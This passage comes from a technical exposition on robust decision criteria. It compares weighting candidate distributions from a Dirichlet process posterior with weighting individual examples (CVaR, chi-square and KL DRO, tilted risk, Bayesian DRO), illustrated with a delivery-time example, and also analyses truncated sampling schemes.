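With only two kinds of trip the resulting choice, θ = 4/3, is still sensible. But suppose that p_0 also gives a one-in-a-million chance to a 1 km trip that takes 10 minutes because of a traffic jam. The loss for that trip is (10 − θ)², and the limiting choice balances it against the loss for a ring-road trip:

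(10 − θ)² = 4(θ − 1)², so θ = 4

Both losses are then 36. The firm would predict four minutes per kilometre, although all twenty of its recorded trips took two minutes or less per kilometre. The empirical risk would be 10.4 instead of 0.40. The prediction would be the same if the chance of a jam were one in a billion instead of one in a million.

The trouble can begin well before the limit. The jam has almost no effect on the firm's choice at β = 2, but at β = 1 it moves the exact minimiser from about 1.41 to about 2.3. Candidates in which jams make up more than half of all trips have a total posterior probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴, but at θ = 1.4 each has an exponential weight of more than 10¹⁶. A temperature that gives mild caution for ordinary losses can therefore give extreme caution if p_0 allows a few very large ones. After 2,000 trips, the candidates with so many jams are so much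 less probable that the jam would matter only for β below about 0.04.

With unbounded losses, the entropic value can even be infinite at a positive β. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states the duality on the condition that the exponential average is finite. Bariletto and Ho guarantee this by assuming a bounded loss, but the squared error with a standard normal p_0, the pairing that gives ridge regression, has no upper bound. There, the prediction error under p_0 has variance 1 + ‖θ‖², and some candidates put nearly all their mass on a single draw from p_0. The exponential average is then infinite whenever

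β < 2(1 + ‖θ‖²)

so for β below 2 the exact criterion is infinite at every θ and can't rank the options. Bariletto and Ho's linear regression experiment avoids this because multiplying the loss by 0.001 divides the threshold by a thousand. A finite set of sampled distributions always gives a finite value, which can hide the problem.

### What each preference model assumes

Economists derive rules like these from axioms about choice. Here an option is a value of θ, which has a risk under each candidate distribution. Plain averaging rests on the independence axiom, under which a person who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. This rules out hedging, which means preferring a mixture of two options to either one alone. Suppose one option has risks of 0.2 and 0.8 under two candidates, and another has 0.8 and 0.2.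 An even mixture has a risk of 0.5 under both, so a cautious person might prefer the mixture.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) therefore requires independence only when the third option has the same value in every state. It adds an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Together with ordering, continuity and monotonicity (an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall), these axioms lead to a hard worst case over a closed, convex set of probability measures.

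The axioms also require that the ranking not depend on the scale of the risks, but the ranking by entropic value does. With β = 0.25, for example, an even chance of a risk of 0.1 or 0.9 has an entropic value of 0.74, so a certain risk of 0.7 is better. Mixing both options equally with one that has no risk halves every risk. The certain risk becomes 0.35 and the entropic value of the gamble becomes 0.32, so the gamble is now better. Under a hard maximum, the certain risk is better in both cases.

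Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, relax the axiom enough to allow such reversals. The ranking may change with the proportions of the mixture, but not with the value of the constant option. In terms of risk, their rule is

max over P of { E_P[R_p] − c(P) }

where the cost c expresses the attitude to ambiguity. The hard maximum sets c to zero inside the ambiguity set and to infinity outside it. The entropic value sets c(P) = β KL(P, Q). Strzalecki shows that this choice of cost is less arbitrary than it looks. Preferences of this form are exactly the ones that are both variational and representable as an average of transformed values, like V.

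Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, keep only the requirements that preferences be complete, transitive, monotone and convex, where convexity again means a taste for mixtures. Bocconi University's *When the Going Gets Uncertain, the Professors Get Going* explains that the models in this broad class differ in their index of uncertainty aversion. The class also covers smooth criteria that no subtracted cost can reproduce. With φ(t) = t² and non-negative risks, for example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

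√(E_Q[R_p²]) = max over P of { E_P[R_p] / √(E_Q[(dP/dQ)²]) }

Here the penalty for moving away from Q divides the risk instead of being subtracted from it. The adversary's optimal P has weights proportional to R_p, which is again proportional to φ'(R_p). So the soft worst-case weights are an adversary's optimal choice here too.

### The case for a hard maximum

A hard maximum makes sense when the learner has no credible way to assign probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler link their rule to the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. A hard maximum has no temperature to set, and its guarantee covers every distribution in the ambiguity set, even those that seemed implausible beforehand.

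The hard rule's weakness is that it depends only on the worst case. Suppose one θ has risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 under three candidates, and another has a risk of 1.0 under all of them. The maximum is 1.0 for both, so the hard rule ranks them equally, while the entropic value is lower for the first at every positive β. Adding one implausible candidate to the ambiguity set can also change the hard solution completely, as the traffic jam did. Wasserstein balls and similar sets avoid this by limiting how far the adversary can go, but then the choice of radius matters as much as β does in the soft version.

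The soft criterion gives a guarantee as well, though only in terms of Q. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(R_p/β) gives, for any δ between 0 and 1,

Q(R_p(θ) ≥ L_β(θ) + β log(1/δ)) ≤ δ

For the firm's θ = 1.5 and β = 0.03, the entropic value is about 0.53. Setting δ = 0.05 adds 0.09, so the posterior probability of a risk above about 0.62 is at most 5 per cent. The actual posterior probability is under 1 per cent. These probabilities give little information about the true risk if the posterior is badly wrong, for instance because the firm has opened a new depot.

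Choosing β to make this bound as tight as possible leads back to a hard maximum, over a much smaller set:

min over β > 0 of { L_β(θ) + β log(1/δ) } = max of E_P[R_p(θ)] over all P with KL(P, Q) ≤ log(1/δ)

Strzalecki calls rules of this kind constraint preferences and notes that they are a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. There is now a fixed limit on how much the adversary can change the weights, instead of a penalty for each unit of change. For δ = 0.05 the limit is 3.0, well below the 55 needed to move all the weight to the candidates with posterior probability 10⁻²⁴.

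## How does weighting distributions differ from weighting individual examples?

In the smooth criterion V, the adversary moves weight between whole distributions, whereas in most DRO methods in machine learning it moves weight between individual examples. In these methods, each of the n observed examples starts with weight 1/n. The adversary replaces these with weights q_1, …, q_n that sum to one, and the learner minimises the largest Σ q_i h_i that the adversary can reach, where h_i is the loss on example i. The main versions differ in how they limit the adversary's choice of weights.

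### Conditional value at risk, chi-square and KL

The simplest limit is a cap of 1/(κn) on each weight, for some fraction κ between 0 and 1. The adversary then does best by spreading all the weight evenly over the worst fraction κ of the examples, so the objective is the average loss over that fraction. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the delivery firm's twenty trips at θ = 1.5, the four ring-road trips have a loss of 1 and the sixteen city trips a loss of 0.25. With κ = 0.2 only the ring-road trips count, and CVaR is 1. With κ = 0.4 four city trips join them, and CVaR is 0.625. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also give an equivalent formula with a threshold t:

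CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/κ) · average of max(h_i − t, 0) }

Examples below the threshold don't affect the gradient, which wastes data. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) adds an entropy penalty that smooths the weights, so easier examples still contribute.

Mandi and colleagues also point out that a large loss may be unavoidable. Suppose route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. Over the worst tenth of cases, A averages 30 minutes and B 40, so A has the lower CVaR of travel time. Regret is the extra time a route takes compared with the best available route. A's regret is 25 minutes when B takes 5, whereas B's regret is never more than 10 minutes, so B has the lower CVaR of regret.

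Chi-square DRO limits the total squared change in the weights:

(1/2n) Σ (n q_i − 1)² ≤ ρ/n

The factor of one half and the radius ρ/n follow Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. To find the worst case, write q_i = 1/n + u_i. The u_i add up to zero, and the constraint says that Σ u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n². With h̄ for the average loss and Var(h) for its variance over the examples, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

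Σ q_i h_i = h̄ + Σ u_i (h_i − h̄) ≤ h̄ + √(2ρ/n²) · √(n Var(h)) = h̄ + √(2ρ Var(h)/n)

The adversary reaches this bound with weights that rise linearly with the loss:

q_i = (1/n) · [1 + √(2ρ/n) · (h_i − h̄)/√Var(h)]

The formula requires only that none of these weights is negative. If some would be, the true worst case is a little lower than the formula's value.

The radius shrinks like 1/n so that the added term is of order √(Var(h)/n), the same order as the sampling error in an average loss. When the loss is convex, the chi-square objective is convex too, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Directly minimising the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation lacks this guarantee, and that objective can have several local minima even when the loss is convex. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with probability at least 1 − C_1 exp(−ρ), the true risk of the chosen θ exceeds the robust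 value by at most C_2 ρ/n, where C_1 and C_2 are constants. In their classification experiments, the method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. In classical problems where ordinary estimation already works well, it adds a bias of order √(ρ/n) to the estimate.

KL-penalised DRO replaces the fixed limit with a charge of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equal weights. By the duality that gave the entropic value, the objective is

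β log( (1/n) Σ exp(h_i/β) )

and example i gets a weight proportional to exp(h_i/β). Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study this objective as tilted empirical risk, with a tilt of 1/β. It has exactly the form of the entropic value, but with the loss on one example in place of the risk under one distribution.

### The size of the difference

Under a Dirichlet process posterior, the risk R_p varies much less than the loss h. To see how much less, suppose the loss takes the value h_j on the piece A_j of the data space, and write p̄_j for the predictive probability of A_j. The random probabilities p(A_j) follow a Dirichlet distribution with total η = α + n, so

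Var(p(A_j)) = p̄_j(1 − p̄_j)/(η + 1) and Cov(p(A_j), p(A_k)) = −p̄_j p̄_k/(η + 1)

The risk is Σ h_j p(A_j). Adding up the variances and covariances gives

Var_Q(R_p) = [Σ p̄_j h_j² − (Σ p̄_j h_j)²]/(η + 1) = Var(h)/(α + n + 1)

where Var(h) is now the variance under the predictive distribution. The second-order expansion of the entropic value adds half the variance divided by β, so weighting distributions adds about

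Var(h)/(2β(α + n + 1))

to the average risk. The same expansion for tilted empirical risk adds Var(h)/(2β), which is larger by a factor of α + n + 1.

Suppose the firm now has 100 trips in the same proportions as before, and α is close to zero, so that every method starts from the empirical distribution. At θ = 1.5 the average loss is 0.40 and Var(h) is 0.09. With β = 1 and ρ = 1, the formulas give:

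| Method | Added at n = 100 | Added at n = 10,000 | Chosen θ at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting distributions | 0.00045 | 0.0000045 | 1.498 |
| Chi-square ball | 0.042 | 0.0042 | 1.42 |
| Tilting examples | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.41 |

The exact figure for tilting examples is 0.052, because the losses are skewed. The chi-square figures are exact. At 100 trips, tilting and the chi-square ball add similar amounts, but only because β and ρ happen to match. With 10,000 trips, the chi-square term is ten times smaller and the term from weighting distributions is a hundred times smaller, while tilting adds as much as before. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes that tilting converges to the entropic risk of the true distribution, so more data doesn't turn it back into ordinary training. A chi-square ball with a fixed radius ρ, which Levy and colleagues use,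 also adds √(2ρ Var(h)) at every sample size.

The ordering of the entropic value and the tilted risk is exact. For each distribution p, Jensen's inequality gives exp(R_p/β) ≤ E_p[exp(h/β)]. Averaging over Q and taking logarithms,

L_β(θ) ≤ β log E_p̄[exp(h(θ, ξ)/β)]

so, at the same β, weighting distributions is never more cautious than tilting examples drawn from the predictive distribution. Within each candidate, large and small losses have already averaged out before φ acts on them.

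The table is awkward for V as a defence against overfitting. The sampling error of the average loss at 100 trips is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, and V at β = 1 adds about a seventieth of that. Its penalty then shrinks like 1/n, faster than the sampling error. V can match the sampling error only if β falls as the sample grows. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention a variant that does this automatically. It minimises L_β + βε over β, which is the hard KL limit on reweighting the posterior described earlier, with radius ε. Putting in the second-order expansion and choosing the best β gives

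average risk + √(2ε Var(h)/(α + n + 1))

With ε = ρ, this formula is almost the same as the chi-square formula, and it adds 0.042 for the firm. So a hard limit on how far the adversary can reweight the posterior gives nearly the same caution as a shrinking chi-square ball around the data.

### One faulty record

Weighting individual examples is risky when some of the data are wrong. Suppose 99 records have a loss of 0.4 and one faulty record has a loss of 10. With β = 1, tilting gives the faulty record 99.3 per cent of the total weight. Weighting distributions raises its share only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, because candidate distributions in which that record is common are very improbable. This protection holds while the loss is well below β(α + n), which is about 100 here. In the earlier example, the traffic jam had so much influence at β = 1 because its loss of about 74 exceeded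 β(α + n) = 25.

When the analyst knows that the data contain errors, it makes sense to give high-loss examples less weight. *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) lets the learner choose the weights that minimise the weighted loss, provided their entropy is at least log((1 − ε)n), where ε is an upper bound on the corrupted fraction. The optimal weights are proportional to exp(−h_i/λ), so they shrink as the loss grows. In a simulated regression with 40 observations and 20 per cent corruption, the method cut the estimation error by almost half relative to ordinary training. Li, Beirami and colleagues also downweight high-loss examples in their framework, by using a negative tilt.

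Choosing the right sign requires knowing how the data arose, because a large loss alone isn't enough to determine it. The model fits both the ring-road trips and the faulty record badly, but the firm wants to give the trips more weight and the record less.

### A case where the two coincide

For one choice of φ, weighting distributions is exactly the same as weighting examples. Let every loss lie below some number c, and take

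φ(r) = (c − r)^(−η), with η = α + n

This is increasing and convex for r < c. The calculation rests on an identity that Cifarelli and Regazzini published in 1979 and that Dolera and Favaro (2026), in *The variance of the Pitman-Yor process*, restate. Let p follow a Dirichlet process with total concentration η and centre p̄. For a function g ≥ 0 with E_p̄[log(1 + g)] finite, and any z > 0,

E[(z + E_p[g])^(−η)] = exp(−η E_p̄[log(z + g)])

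The left-hand side averages over random distributions, whereas the right-hand side depends only on their centre. *Functionals of Dirichlet processes, the Cifarelli-Regazzini identity and Beta-Gamma processes* notes that some authors call this equality the Markov–Krein identity. According to *The two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet point process* (2007), the name comes from the case η = 1, which involves a transform of the kind Markov and Krein used to study moments.

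The application to V is a derivation from the identity, not a result of Dolera and Favaro's. Let M be an upper bound on the loss with M < c, and set g = M − h and z = c − M. Then z + E_p[g] = c − R_p(θ), and the identity becomes

V(θ) = E_Q[(c − R_p(θ))^(−η)] = exp(−η E_p̄[log(c − h(θ, ξ))])

Taking logarithms and dividing by η, minimising V is the same as minimising

E_p̄[−log(c − h(θ, ξ))]

This is an ordinary average over single examples. Its gradient is E_p̄[∇h/(c − h)], so each example gets weight 1/(c − h), and the learner does not need to sample distributions.

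Two data points are enough to check the formula. Let their losses be h_1 and h_2, and let their random probabilities follow a Dirichlet(1, 1) distribution, so that η = 2 and the probability w of the second point is uniform between 0 and 1. With a = c − h_1 and b = c − h_2,

E[(c − R_p)^(−2)] = ∫ from 0 to 1 of dw/(a + (b − a)w)² = (1/a − 1/b)/(b − a) = 1/(ab)

When a = b, the integrand is constant and the answer is 1/a². The right-hand side of the identity is exp(−2(½ log a + ½ log b)), which also equals 1/(ab).

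The catch is in the exponent. The coefficient of ambiguity aversion for this φ is

φ''(r)/φ'(r) = (α + n + 1)/(c − r)

so the learner becomes more averse with every new observation. This growth cancels the shrinking variance of R_p. If m is the average risk, the penalty is

½ · (α + n + 1)/(c − m) · Var(h)/(α + n + 1) = Var(h)/(2(c − m))

which is the penalty for tilting examples with β = c − m. In the smooth ambiguity model φ describes the decision-maker's taste, and there is no obvious reason why a taste for caution should increase in proportion to the sample size.

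The constant c is also a problem. With c = 2 and θ = 1.5, each ring-road trip gets 1.75 times the weight of a city trip. But if the prior guess allows a traffic jam with a loss of 72, c must be larger than 72 for that θ to be admissible. At c = 100, the ring-road trips get less than 1 per cent more weight than the city trips, which leaves almost no protection against ordinary losses. With a squared error and a normal p_0, no value of c is large enough.

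The exponential φ approaches similar weights if β shrinks in proportion to 1/(α + n). With finitely many data points, the Dirichlet density is roughly proportional to exp(−η KL(p̄, p)) when η is large. Multiplying it by exp(R_p/β) and keeping only the largest contribution to the average gives

L_β(θ) ≈ max over p of { R_p(θ) − βη KL(p̄, p) }

This is a KL penalty on changing the weights of examples, with the two distributions in the opposite order from that used in tilted empirical risk. The maximising p multiplies each example's predictive probability by βη/(c − h), where c is now chosen to make the resulting probabilities sum to one. For the firm with 100 trips and β = 0.01, this reweighting raises the ring-road share from 0.20 to 0.38 and gives an entropic value of 0.459, which agrees with the exact value to three decimal places. So the difference between weighting distributions and weighting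 examples depends on β staying fixed as the data grow.

### Bayesian DRO

Shapiro and colleagues' main method combines a posterior with an ambiguity set. The analyst first assumes that the data come from some parametric family f_ψ, such as exponential distributions with rate ψ, and computes a posterior for ψ. Since the family may be wrong, the method surrounds each f_ψ with a KL ball of radius ε, finds the worst risk in each ball, and averages over the posterior:

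min_θ E_ψ[ max over p with KL(p, f_ψ) ≤ ε of R_p(θ) ]

For small ε, the worst risk in a ball is approximately the mean loss under f_ψ plus √(2ε) times the standard deviation of the loss. So Bayesian DRO weights examples within each candidate distribution, then averages across the candidates without further weighting. V instead takes a plain average within each distribution and weights the distributions.

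V and Bayesian DRO can give very different results, as the two firms from earlier with the same average risk but different beliefs show. For the firm that is certain of a 26 per cent share of ring-road trips, V has only one distribution to weight, so it equals the average risk, while Bayesian DRO with ε = 0.01 adds about 0.02 at θ = 1.416. For the firm that expects either all ring-road trips or none, the entropic value at β = 0.1 is 0.57, against an average risk of 0.43. Bayesian DRO adds nothing for this firm at any ε, because a KL ball around a distribution with only one kind of trip contains no other distribution.

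With a fixed ε, Bayesian DRO does not become less cautious as the posterior narrows, which makes sense for a method that guards against a wrong model. Gotoh and colleagues likewise find that learning the parameters does not remove sensitivity to errors in the likelihood.

Shapiro and colleagues tested Bayesian DRO on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. In one experiment, true demand followed a truncated normal distribution but the model assumed an exponential one. They set the radius ε just large enough to include a distribution under which the best order for the observed data would be optimal. Averaged over 200 repetitions with 20 observations each, the mean cost was 33.2 and the variance 601, compared with 32.2 and 833 for the plain Bayesian average, so the cost was about 3 per cent higher on average but much steadier. Across a range of radii, a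 Wasserstein ball of order 2 gave a better trade-off between mean and variance in this experiment, but Bayesian DRO did better when the assumed model was correct.

### Ambiguity sets built from a posterior

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that Bayesian DRO has no single worst-case distribution, since each ψ has its own. It also needs two layers of sampling, of parameters and then of data. They propose two single sets instead:

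- all p with KL(p, p̄) ≤ ε, a ball around the predictive distribution
- all p with E_ψ[KL(p, f_ψ)] ≤ ε, a limit on the average divergence from the candidates

The KL ball around p̄ again gives exponential weights on examples. At the same ε, its worst-case risk is at least as high as the Bayesian DRO objective, because the worst risk in a KL ball is a concave function of the ball's centre. The exponential average of the cost can also be infinite. For example, a normal model with unknown variance has a Student-t predictive distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average is infinite even for a linear cost.

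The set based on average divergence avoids this for exponential families, a class that includes the normal, exponential and many other standard distributions. There, with a conjugate prior,

E_ψ[KL(p, f_ψ)] = KL(p, f_ψ̂) + G

where ψ̂ is the posterior mean of the natural parameter and G ≥ 0 measures the spread of the posterior. The set is therefore a KL ball around f_ψ̂ with radius ε − G, and it is empty if ε < G. One odd consequence is that, with ε fixed, the ball gets larger as the posterior narrows and G falls. An analyst who wants less caution with more data has to lower ε as well.

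The main advantage of these sets over Bayesian DRO is computational. On newsvendor problems with 20 observations, they did most clearly better when the solver could use only 25 or 100 simulated demands. With 900, the methods performed about equally in two of the three settings. On a portfolio of 28 Dow Jones stocks, the average-divergence set and Bayesian DRO had similar trade-offs between mean and variance, but the average-divergence set took about 0.01 seconds to solve, while Bayesian DRO took several seconds. The ball around the predictive distribution did worse than both.

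More recent work tries to use the posterior to set the size of the ambiguity set, or to restrict the set to what the posterior can't describe. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) picks the smallest set of parameters that has at least a required posterior probability. *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) assumes that the data have an elliptical distribution, defined by a centre, a covariance-like matrix and a distribution of scaled distances from the centre. It uses a posterior for the centre and the matrix, and an ambiguity set for the distribution of distances.

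*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) addresses a problem with averaging robust values over a posterior. Suppose all losses are 0 under one candidate distribution and 1 under another, and the two candidates are equally likely. The CVaR over the worst tenth is 0 under the first and 1 under the second, so the average is 0.5. But in the equal mixture of the two, the worst tenth of losses are all 1, so its CVaR is 1. Averaging the two CVaRs therefore makes the ambiguous situation look better than a known mixture with the same overall probabilities, which is the opposite of ambiguity aversion. The paper instead converts the posterior and an attitude to ambiguity into an ambiguity set, and takes the worst CVaR, or other statistic, over that set. Under continuity conditions, the set shrinks to a point as the posterior concentrates on the true distribution.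 If the model family excludes the true distribution, the set can shrink around the wrong distribution, so the paper adds a separate KL-based safeguard.

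## How are plausible distributions sampled, and what does the approximation change?

The smooth criterion V averages over every distribution in the posterior Q, and in general no formula gives that average. Bariletto and Ho therefore replace Q with N sampled distributions. Each one is a list of data points ξ_ij, called atoms, with weights w_ij that add up to one. The computer then minimises

V̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i φ( Σ_j w_ij h(θ, ξ_ij) )

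N is the number of distributions used to approximate Q, and T is the number of atoms in each. If the prior guess p_0 is continuous, an exact draw from the Dirichlet process has infinitely many atoms, so any finite T gives only an approximation.

### Three ways to draw a distribution

Stick-breaking starts with a stick of length one and breaks off a random piece for each atom. With η = α + n, the weight of atom j is

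p_j = B_j × (1 − B_1)(1 − B_2)…(1 − B_{j−1}), with each B_j ~ Beta(1, η)

The atoms are drawn from the predictive distribution. With probability n/η, an atom copies a randomly chosen record, and with probability α/η, it is a fresh draw from p_0. After T stick breaks, one last atom receives the remaining weight. *Markov Stick-breaking Processes* (2026) traces stick-breaking to Halmos in 1944 and its popularity to Sethuraman's 1994 paper on the Dirichlet process.

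One displayed formula in Bariletto and Ho's appendix multiplies the earlier B_i instead of the earlier 1 − B_i, and the 2025 follow-up repeats the error. With η = 100, the resulting weights would add up to about 0.01 on average instead of 1. The algorithms in both papers use the correct formula.

The Multinomial-Dirichlet scheme fixes the number of atoms, T, in advance. It draws the atoms from the predictive distribution, draws T gamma variables with shape η/T, and divides each gamma variable by their sum to get the weights. The weights follow a Dirichlet(η/T, …, η/T) distribution, and the result approaches the Dirichlet process as T grows. Bariletto and Ho recommend this scheme because its weights are more balanced than those from stick-breaking, and they use it in their simulations with T = 50 and N between 200 and 300. At η = 100 and T = 50, each weight averages 0.02 with a standard deviation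 of 0.014, whereas under stick-breaking the last atom gets an average weight of 0.61.

The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, uses each of the n records once as an atom, with Dirichlet(1, …, 1) weights. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes it as the non-informative limit of a Dirichlet process posterior, which here means α = 0. The bootstrap samples the posterior exactly in that limit, so N is the only setting left to choose.

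When α = 0 and T = n, Bariletto and Ho's Multinomial-Dirichlet scheme draws its weights from the same distribution as the Bayesian bootstrap, but it draws its atoms with replacement. At n = 100, any given record is therefore missing from about 37 per cent of the sampled distributions. Bariletto and Ho remark that the scheme reduces to the Bayesian bootstrap in this case, but the Bayesian bootstrap includes every record in each sampled distribution.

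### The truncation bound

For stick-breaking, Bariletto and Ho bound the largest error of V̂ over all θ. If losses lie between 0 and K, and M_φ is the largest slope of φ on that range, the error is at most

M_φ K · ((α + n)/(α + n + 1))^T + ε

with a probability that approaches one as N grows. The power of T is the average length of the leftover stick, since each break leaves a fraction η/(η + 1) on average. For α near 0, n = 100 and T = 50, it is 0.61.

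With K = 1 and β = 1, the first term is then 2.72 × 0.61 = 1.65. But V can only lie between 0 and 1.72, so the bound is almost uninformative. The part that depends on N is conservative too. Even with a single parameter and the other constants set to one, achieving ε = 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires N of about 25,000.

Reducing the leftover to 0.01 takes 463 breaks at η = 100 and about 46,000 at η = 10,000. Instead of fixing the number of breaks T, one can keep breaking until the leftover falls below a chosen ε. *Stochastic approximations to the Pitman-Yor process* (2018) studies this kind of stopping rule, which controls the error of every draw but makes T random. It still takes about as many breaks, averaging 1 + η log(1/ε), or about 460 at η = 100 and ε = 0.01.

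Catalano and Lavenant (2024), in *Hierarchical Integral Probability Metrics*, point out that the literature rarely mentions this weakness, although every posterior from a large dataset has a large η. They measured how far each finite scheme is from the true process, using a distance between distributions over distributions. The Multinomial-Dirichlet scheme was more reliable than stick-breaking with 50 atoms and a large concentration, but stick-breaking did better once the number of atoms was well above the concentration. Their numerical comparison covers only one-dimensional data.

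### What a small T does to the criterion

A bound on the error doesn't show its direction, but a short calculation does. In both truncated schemes the atoms are independent draws from the predictive distribution, and the weights don't depend on them. For given weights, the variance of Σ w_j h(θ, ξ_j) is Var(h) Σ w_j², and its mean is always the plain average risk. Therefore

Var(sampled risk) = Var(h) · E[Σ w_j²]

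For the exact posterior, E[Σ w_j²] is 1/(η + 1), which gives the variance Var(h)/(α + n + 1) from before. For the Multinomial-Dirichlet scheme, the Dirichlet distribution gives

E[Σ w_j²] = T · (η/T)(η/T + 1)/(η(η + 1)) = (1 + η/T)/(η + 1)

so the scheme multiplies the variance of R_p by 1 + η/T. At η = 100 and T = 50, that is a factor of 3. The extra variance arises because T redrawn points represent the predictive distribution imperfectly, even before the random weights come in.

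For stick-breaking, E[B_j²] = 2/((η + 1)(η + 2)) and E[(1 − B_j)²] = η/(η + 2). Summing the geometric series for the T pieces and adding the squared leftover gives

E[Σ w_j²] = (1 + η(η/(η + 2))^T)/(η + 1)

At the same values, the factor is 1 + 100 × 0.37, or about 38. Nearly all of the increase comes from the last atom, which puts well over half of each sampled distribution's probability on a single data point.

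The caution in V is roughly the variance of the risk divided by 2β, so it grows by the same factor. For the delivery firm at θ = 1.5, with α near 0, β = 1 and T = 50, this approximation gives:

| Scheme | Variance factor at n = 100 | Added to the average risk at n = 100 | Added at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.0000045 |
| Multinomial-Dirichlet | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
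| Stick-breaking | 38 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| One atom per distribution | 101 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The last row is tilted empirical risk. With T = 1, each sampled distribution is a single example, so weighting distributions is the same as weighting examples. A larger T moves the criterion away from tilted empirical risk, but at n = 10,000, truncated stick-breaking with 50 breaks is still very close to it. A method chosen for weighting whole distributions would therefore in practice weight individual trips, and would be as sensitive to a faulty record as tilted empirical risk is.

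The Multinomial-Dirichlet scheme has a milder version of this problem. If T stays fixed while n grows, the Dirichlet weights become nearly equal, and V̂ approaches an average of φ over the mean losses of random batches of T examples. As the posterior narrows, the added caution levels off at Var(h)/(2βT) instead of falling to zero.

To second order, multiplying the variance by 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3. With η = 100 and T = 50, an analyst who wants the caution of β = 1 can therefore set β = 3. Choosing β by cross-validation makes this adjustment automatically if η/T is the same in the final fit. A β chosen on small subsets of the data would be too low for the full dataset if T didn't grow as well.

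The factor is about 3 in Bariletto and Ho's regression simulations, which use 100 observations, and only 1.3 to 1.5 in their estimate of a normal mean from 13 observations. Both are small compared with the thousandfold weakening caused by their scaling of the loss.

### Why keep T small and N large?

Bariletto and colleagues nevertheless advise keeping T fairly small for large datasets and raising N instead, for computational reasons. Each gradient step uses one sampled distribution and needs T evaluations of the loss and its gradient, however large N is, so T acts like the batch size in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A large N also ensures that all the records get used. For example, 300 distributions of 50 atoms contain 15,000 atoms, so each of 100 records appears about 150 times.

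Raising N reduces the random error of the average but doesn't change the variance of each sampled risk, so the learner gets a more precise estimate of a criterion that is still too cautious.

Random error also matters. For the firm with 100 trips, the average ring-road share over 300 Multinomial-Dirichlet draws varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.004, which moves the chosen θ by about 0.006. At β = 1, the exact criterion moves θ by 0.002 from its plain-average value, and the inflated criterion moves it by about 0.006. An analyst comparing the robust choice with the plain average could therefore easily mistake sampling noise for an effect of the robust criterion. Quadrupling the number of draws, N, halves the noise.

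Rare, large losses cause an error in the other direction. In the traffic-jam example, with twenty trips and α = 5, about 3,000 of the 15,000 atoms come from p_0, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a jam. More than 99 per cent of runs therefore contain no jam and give a θ near 1.4, whereas the exact minimiser at β = 1 is about 2.3. The average of V̂ over all possible runs would still be too high, because the few runs with a jam dominate it. Most firms would prefer 1.4 minutes per kilometre, but they would get it here because the sample was too small to include the event that the criterion penalises most.

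### Keeping every record

Most of the variance inflation comes from redrawing data that the learner already has. Fong, Lyddon and Holmes (2019), in *Scalable Nonparametric Sampling from Multimodal Posteriors with the Posterior Bootstrap*, avoid this by keeping all n records as atoms and adding T draws from p_0. The weights follow

Dirichlet(1, …, 1, α/T, …, α/T)

with n ones. They fit a separate θ to each sampled distribution, because they want a posterior for θ, but the same draws could be used in V̂. Repeating the variance calculation gives a factor of

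1 + (α²/(ηT)) · Var_0(h)/Var(h)

where Var_0(h) is the variance of the loss under p_0. For the firm with 100 trips, α = 5, T = 50 and an even split as the prior guess, the factor is 1.007, compared with 3.1 for the Multinomial-Dirichlet scheme.

Stick-breaking also works well if it handles only the prior part of the posterior. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) gives the records a share γ ~ Beta(n, α), divided among them by Bayesian bootstrap weights, and gives the remaining 1 − γ to a Dirichlet process with concentration α. With α = 5, 50 breaks leave only about 0.0001 of the prior part unassigned, whereas applying them to the whole posterior would leave 0.62 of it unassigned.

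The drawback is that each sampled distribution now has n + T atoms. For the firm, 150 atoms instead of 50 adds little computation, but with a million records, every gradient step would go through the full dataset. Taking a random batch of atoms within each distribution would reduce the computation, but the curvature of φ then generally biases the gradient.

When α is very small, the prior part can be dropped, which leaves the Bayesian bootstrap. Bariletto and Ho advise against this because the bootstrap considers only distributions on the observed points, and a finite sample gives only partial information about what can occur. Fong and colleagues, however, suggest that α = 0 may be suitable when data points far outnumber parameters. *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026) supports them for large samples, because the exact posterior and the Bayesian bootstrap agree to first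 order as n grows with the prior fixed.

That agreement concerns the ordinary spread of an estimate, not high-loss events missing from the sample. But the bootstrap avoids the infinite values that the exact criterion can take when the loss is squared error and p_0 is normal. The choice between the two depends on whether the analyst trusts p_0 to describe unseen cases.

### Several data sources

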